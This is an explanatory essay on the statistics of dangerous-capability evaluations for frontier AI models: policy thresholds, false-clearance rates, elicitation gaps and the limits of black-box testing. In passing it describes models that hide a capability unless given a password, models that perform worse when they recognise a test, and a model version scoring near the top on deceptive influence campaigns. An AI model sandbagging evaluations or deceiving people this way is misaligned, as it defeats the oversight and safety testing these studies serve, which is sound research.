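The comparison also sets the model's average over eight attempts against the best person's score. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that one of the model's attempts predicted the sequences' measured properties better than any of the people had. An average is reasonable if a user can't tell which attempt is best, but the model's best attempts matter more if the user can check the results.

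### From cut-offs to overall judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required it to decide, for each model and type of danger, whether the model needed a particular level of safeguards, so in its system cards it emphasised whether each evaluation could "rule out" or "rule in" a capability. Under the new policy, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but it gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under this policy.

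Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective evaluations. The remaining evidence was more uncertain, including performance trends and staff reports that were "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

Replacing fixed cut-offs with executives' judgment makes the error rate harder to check. An outsider can calculate how often a fixed cut-off would clear a model at the capability threshold, but not how often a group of executives would clear it after reading several kinds of evidence. Still, the earlier cut-offs did not bind the executives, and a test that every new model passes can't show that a capability is absent.

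Anthropic has kept some numerical rules. For Mythos Preview, it asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help with catastrophic weapons from 0 to 4. If at least a third of them (and no fewer than three) gave it a 4, Anthropic would treat this as a meaningful sign that the model could help create novel weapons. None of the experts gave it a 4. If a third of such experts would give a 4, the chance that 12 independent raters would all give less is below 1%. The result is therefore convincing evidence of what such experts think, even though the sample is about as small as in the uplift trials, but it can't show whether a third is the right proportion.

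The meaning of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons originally covered models that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat. When it assessed Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that this wording, read literally, already applied to many models, because these models make people generally more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording to match the much larger effect it had in mind. The new threshold requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic believes its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold.

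One exercise for Mythos 5.1 was directly relevant to the new wording. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without specialists beat one of the teams that had them.

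The exercise had only five teams, too few for any ranking to show a difference between specialists and generalists that was significant at the 5% level. Even if the two groups were equally good, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in 10 by chance. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which suggests a dangerous capability. It still judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold, because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

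### A narrow interval for research ability

The 2026 policy also changed the threshold for automated research. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition partly addresses a concern METR raised about the Opus 4.6 case, that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it.

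Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, giving most weight to its staff's daily experience with the model. It also used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), and Anthropic saw no further acceleration compared with other recent models.

The interval is probably too narrow if it is meant to cover uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic calculates it by fitting the index 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results are similar. For a score that behaves like an average, the results vary half as much as they would between independent sets of the full size, so a correct interval would be about twice as wide. A wider interval makes a change in the trend harder to detect, but it doesn't reverse the decision, which rested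 mainly on other evidence.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 over 10 business days before its release. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

### An inconclusive result and the burden of proof

The most unusual finding for Mythos 5.1 was that a version without its usual harmlessness training reached the score range associated with Anthropic's second tier of manipulation risk. That tier covers a model that can run deceptive influence campaigns with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with people and change their beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic tested this version on two simulated campaigns, with eight attempts at each difficulty level. At the highest level, its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5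 out of 32.

Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test no longer clearly distinguished levels of ability near the threshold. The targets were also simulated by Claude, while the tier depends partly on what happens to real people. Both objections are reasonable, and neither concerns sampling error, so even 800 attempts would not resolve them.

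The consequences of an inconclusive result depend on whether the developer presumes danger or requires proof of it. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. In 2026, it could not establish that Mythos 5.1 had reached the second manipulation tier, so it did not treat the model as having reached it. In Anthropic's defence, the fully trained versions of the model refused both campaigns, and the company said it was still strengthening its safeguards and developing a more realistic evaluation.

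Anthropic has continued to err on the side of caution on biological weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, while acknowledging that this is hard to establish with confidence. It also further restricts some of the model's biology capabilities, even though it judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. A statistical error in a test can't remove safeguards that apply regardless of the result. The remaining questions are whether the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold.

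Anthropic's scoring also adds some caution, because for many automated tests the reported score is the best among several snapshots (versions of the model saved during training). If five equally capable snapshots had independent errors, the best score would be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average, which would act as a small guard band. The uplift trials don't have this margin, because they take so long that they generally use only one earlier snapshot.

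### Lines that people choose

Many of these thresholds were chosen rather than estimated from data. Nobody has shown by measurement that danger begins at 1.8 critical failures, a third of experts or a doubling of research progress. A chosen threshold has no sampling error, and testing more people will not improve it. It can still be in the wrong place, as Anthropic came to believe about the threshold of 4.5 failures.

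When a threshold is fixed, all the sampling error is also in the score. Anthropic set a threshold at half of 45 difficult programming tasks, or 22.5 solved. Over 10 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, which Anthropic described as below the threshold. If repeated attempts were as strongly correlated as those of the GPT-5 agent in METR's data, the 95% upper limit for similar tasks would be about 26 out of 45, so the result would not be enough to conclude that the model was below the threshold. The result had no practical effect, because Anthropic had already met the safety requirements attached to that threshold.

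Testing people can replace a guess about expert performance with an estimate. Researchers at SecureBio, which wrote a set of questions about creative biology, first expected human experts to score about 10% on them. When biologists with PhDs answered some of the questions, they scored 14%. Such an estimate has sampling error, which a developer can calculate and allow for.

Uplift ratios combine a chosen multiplier with an estimated control score. More participants in the Opus 4 trial would have made the control score more precise, but could not have shown whether 2.8 was the right multiplier. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

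OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert thresholds are also chosen lines. Google builds lead time into its thresholds, which leaves a gap similar to a guard band. But if a model improves enough to use up that gap before the next assessment, none of it is left to cover test error.

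## Errors that stay outside the calculation

Suppose a well-prompted model would succeed in half of its attempts at a class of laboratory tasks, which puts it exactly at a capability threshold of 50%. With the developer's prompts, it succeeds only 45% of the time. The developer runs 1,000 independent trials and counts 450 successes. A Bayesian analysis that starts with almost no prior knowledge gives a 95% probability that the success rate is between about 42% and 48%, and a probability below 0.1% that it is 50% or more.

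The calculation is correct, but it describes the success rate with those particular prompts. A posterior distribution spreads probability only over the possibilities in the statistical model, and this model has no term for what better prompts would add. Adding layers for the grader or the choice of tasks would widen the interval but leave it centred near 45%.

### More trials make a constant bias worse

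Let d be the number of percentage points by which weak prompting or a similar flaw lowers the score, and u the number by which other flaws raise it. Let g be any extra guard band the developer adds beyond the one the test requires. The developer then clears a model exactly at the threshold with probability

Φ(z_α + (d − u − g)/s_t),

where s_t is the standard error of the score and z_α is −1.645 for a 5% test, as before. With 100 trials, the standard error is 5 points. If weak prompting lowers the score by one standard error, the false-clearance rate rises from 5% to about 26%.

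| Trials | Cut-off for a 5% test | False clearances if the score is 5 points too low | If it is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.6% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 45.9% | 64% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 94% | almost none |

As the developer adds trials, the cut-off rises towards 50% but the model's typical score stays at 45%, so a constant downward bias pushes the false-clearance rate towards 100%. Random calibration error pushes it towards 50% at most. An upward bias makes false clearances rarer but causes more false alarms. With 100 trials and an upward bias of 5 points, a model with a true success rate of 35% fails to clear about 36% of the time, compared with 9% without the bias.

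The developer can include the bias in the calculation by giving it a prior distribution. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that the developer's prompts lower the score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The cut-off for 100 trials then falls from 41.8% to about 33%, and with 1,000 trials it is only about 36%. More trials with the same prompts can't reduce the uncertainty about the bias. To reduce it, the developer has to vary the elicitation and see how much the score changes.

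### How much better elicitation adds

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write on each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget. The last column applies a gap of that size to the 100-trial test above.

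| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain | False clearances with such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 77% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 75% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 6% |
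| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 6% |

The averages for the first two benchmarks are rough because the gains varied by 10 or 11 points between models and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The gains on the programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

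On hacking tasks, a limited token budget can make models look much less capable than they are. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million, so even those scores understate what the models could do. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate rather than METR's 50%, from roughly two hours to 14. A developer with a threshold of eight hours, one working day, would find these models below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

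AISI also gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. With a threshold of 20%, the exact 100-trial test described earlier would almost always clear this model at the smaller budget and almost never at the larger one. Most attackers could afford the larger budget, since an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average.

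Other settings can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 scores models on how efficiently they play unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the score rose to 38.3%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a similar change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. The better setup was also cheaper, so a developer can't assume that spending more on a test makes up for a poor setup.

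Better elicitation doesn't always help, though. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Yet the success rate hardly changed as the budget grew, and going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gave almost no benefit, so the models may have been stuck rather than short of tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little when feedback is weak. If so, larger budgets may add less to written biology plans than to hacking, although further training could still raise the scores of those plans.

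Weak elicitation pushes towards false clearance, and a model that performs worse when it recognises a test pushes the same way.

### Biases towards false alarms

A test task is often easier than the activity it represents. Someone making a weapon has to find materials, handle them correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. A written question about a failed experiment states the problem and requires no practical skill, so a model could pass the test and still be of limited use to a novice. ARC Prize similarly says that its games have fixed rules and goals that do not reflect the complexity of the real world.

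If easier tasks raise every score by 10 points, a model at the 50% threshold almost never clears the 100-trial test. But a harmless model with a true success rate of 35% also fails to clear it about 74% of the time. Tasks that are too narrow can bias scores the other way, because a real attacker may use an approach that nobody tested.

Generous scoring also raises measured success rates. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who couldn't recognise the good answer wouldn't benefit from it.

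Telling the model whether each answer is correct can also overstate what it would achieve alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback may be realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it is less realistic for a biological plan that takes months to try.

Developers often test versions of a model without refusals, which score higher on dangerous tasks than the released model would. This provides a safety margin against people who can't get around the refusals, but for people who can, it only removes a bias that would make the model look safer than it is. Reporting the highest score from several snapshots of the model also adds a small margin.

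These upward biases can offset weak elicitation, but a developer shouldn't count on them to cancel it. If weak elicitation lowers the score by 12 points and easier tasks raise it by 10, the score is still 2 points too low. The false-clearance rate is then about 11% with 100 trials and about 35% with 1,000. Widening the guard band by 2 points would bring both rates back to 5%, but the developer would need to know the net bias to choose that width.

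### Certifying several environments at once

Even with perfect elicitation, a result for one kind of user may not apply to another. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when one set of tests can support conclusions about several environments. An environment is a known mix of test items, such as the requests that chemistry students make. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average score in each of m environments, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimate is within ε of the true average.

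If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to m. Looking only for the most dangerous environment is no easier, because it could be any of them.

If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw tests from one shared mix, q. For an environment with mix p, each result gets a weight of p(z)/q(z), which is how many times more common item z is in that environment than in the shared mix. The weighted average is correct for that environment on average, but large weights make it noisy. Wu and colleagues measure this noise with

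χ²(p‖q) = the average, over items drawn from q, of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

The χ²-radius, V, is the largest of these values across the environments when the evaluator picks the shared mix that makes the largest value as small as possible. The number of tests needed is then at most of the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε².

For a given V, doubling the number of environments therefore adds only a little to the cost.

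Suppose there are 20 groups of users, and no request is more than twice as common in any group as in the shared mix. Then V is at most 1. If the model succeeds half the time in each group, 300 shared tests are enough to estimate every group's success rate with a standard error of at most 5 points. Testing the groups separately would take 2,000 tests. But if one group makes some requests 20 times as often as they appear in the shared mix, the same precision could take up to 3,900 shared tests, while testing that group directly would take 100.

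Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for methods of this kind, provided no environment depends too heavily on items that are extremely rare in the shared mix. They also extend the method to infinitely many environments when a finite set approximates them all. In every case, they assume the evaluator knows the environments in advance. A developer may know what its ordinary users ask but has to guess at the requests of future attackers.

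### A few dangerous inputs among a trillion

Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, can't in general establish that no input produces a dangerous answer.

Their proof compares two programs. One never fails, and the other fails only on a block of consecutive inputs in a random position. Suppose each input is a string of 40 ones and zeros, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and the block contains 270,000 of them. An evaluator who tries a million inputs has about a 75% chance of missing the whole block. If that happens, the results are identical for both programs, so whatever the evaluator concludes is wrong for one of them. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results have all been the same.

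An evaluator who makes T queries to a program with 2ⁿ possible inputs cannot, by any method, reliably estimate the number of failures to within M if T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4. The faulty program can be simple, since it only has to check whether an input falls between two numbers.

This is consistent with the earlier bounds for results with no successes. After a million clean random trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, and the faulty program's rate of about one in four million is within that bound. That may be safe enough for a user who sends random inputs, but it is less reassuring if an attacker can search for the failures or learn about them from someone else.

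The proof covers Boolean circuits, which are simple models of computation. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but do not prove them. They also describe an exception, in which the evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function (whether a chosen set of input digits contains an odd number of ones). A program that computes the wrong parity function fails on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the error only about once in a million times. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure that makes errors this easy to detect.

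### How limited tests delay detection

An earlier theoretical model describes what happens when evaluators lack good tests for the more serious dangers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a scale from 0 to 10. Each level has a test sensitivity, r, which describes how readily the tests detect danger there. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects something. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

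exp(−∫ r(v) dv), with the integral running from x to y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at an average of about 1/k levels below the true danger. Once the true danger is a distance s beyond a threshold, the chance that the evaluators have not yet detected the crossing is e^(−ks).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and compare tests with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one level per time step, evaluators who detect the crossing do so after an average of 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and about 1.5 with the less sensitive ones. They almost never miss the crossing with the more sensitive tests, but miss it about 8% of the time with the others. If sensitivity above level 6 falls to 0.1 because nobody has built tests for those dangers, the chances of missing the crossing rise to about 9% and 41%, respectively. If the threshold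 lies well inside the poorly tested range, both chances exceed 80%.

In this model, a system exactly at the threshold always goes undetected, so the model has no equivalent of a 5% false-clearance rate at that point. For the chance of a miss to fall below 5%, the danger has to exceed the threshold by 1.5 levels with the more sensitive tests and by six levels with the less sensitive ones. The scale does not extend six levels above the threshold.

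Bova and colleagues expect competition between developers to reduce spending on difficult tests. They recommend dividing the budget between tests just above the last estimate and tests around a distant threshold. Evaluators who test only just above their last estimate can fall further behind, because that estimate was already too low. Those who test only around the threshold may miss danger rising towards it.

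The downward bias comes partly from the model's assumption that there are no false detections, so the model can't show whether real evaluations understate danger overall. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and found it hard to infer sensitivities from published evaluations. They left a full case study and a similar model for upper bounds on danger to future work.

Later research has addressed separate parts of the problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's exact tests help evaluators decide when a capability is absent, and AISI has measured how many more hard tasks models solve as budgets grow. Neither provides the sensitivity curve that Bova's model requires.

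### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. A success proves that the model can do the task, but after a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether better methods would have produced a success.

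Their main example is an older test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model at first succeeded on 5% of the cases. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding, the software and tools around the model, and it succeeded on 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. An ordinary guard band would not have covered that gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, cites work by METR in which better elicitation made more difference on some tasks than a newer version of the model did.

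Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a more limited upper bound, on the harm that particular people could do with a model in a particular deployment. This doesn't require knowing the best score that anyone could ever get from the model. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds test tasks that are similar to the real activity or easier, and has a skilled team try to get the highest score. It then uses the result to estimate a limit on real harm.

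A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. If the team can't cause harm with it, the terrorists probably can't either. The developer repeats the test from time to time so that the team can also use any better methods published since the last one.

The two sides disagree less about misuse by people than it first appears. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss some. They also doubt that evaluators can match a hostile government, whose abilities are secret and which might steal the model. Redwood Research agrees that no team can substitute for the whole research community, so the bound becomes much harder to defend once anyone can download and modify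 the model.

The upper bound is harder to defend when the danger comes from a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. Developers can train the model directly on dangerous tasks. But if they have only 10 such tasks and train on five, poor performance on the other five may not reflect the model's real ability. Training on human examples can also fail to draw out the model's full ability when it would do better with a strategy people don't use. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

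Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without one. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered the capability from the models that hid it best. A developer who relied on prompting alone would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't do the task.

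Developers don't always justify the assumptions behind an upper bound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% on how well it showed that its elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. The developer's framework listed suitable methods, including prompt engineering, further training and tools, but didn't give evidence that they were thorough enough or connect them to what attackers might do.
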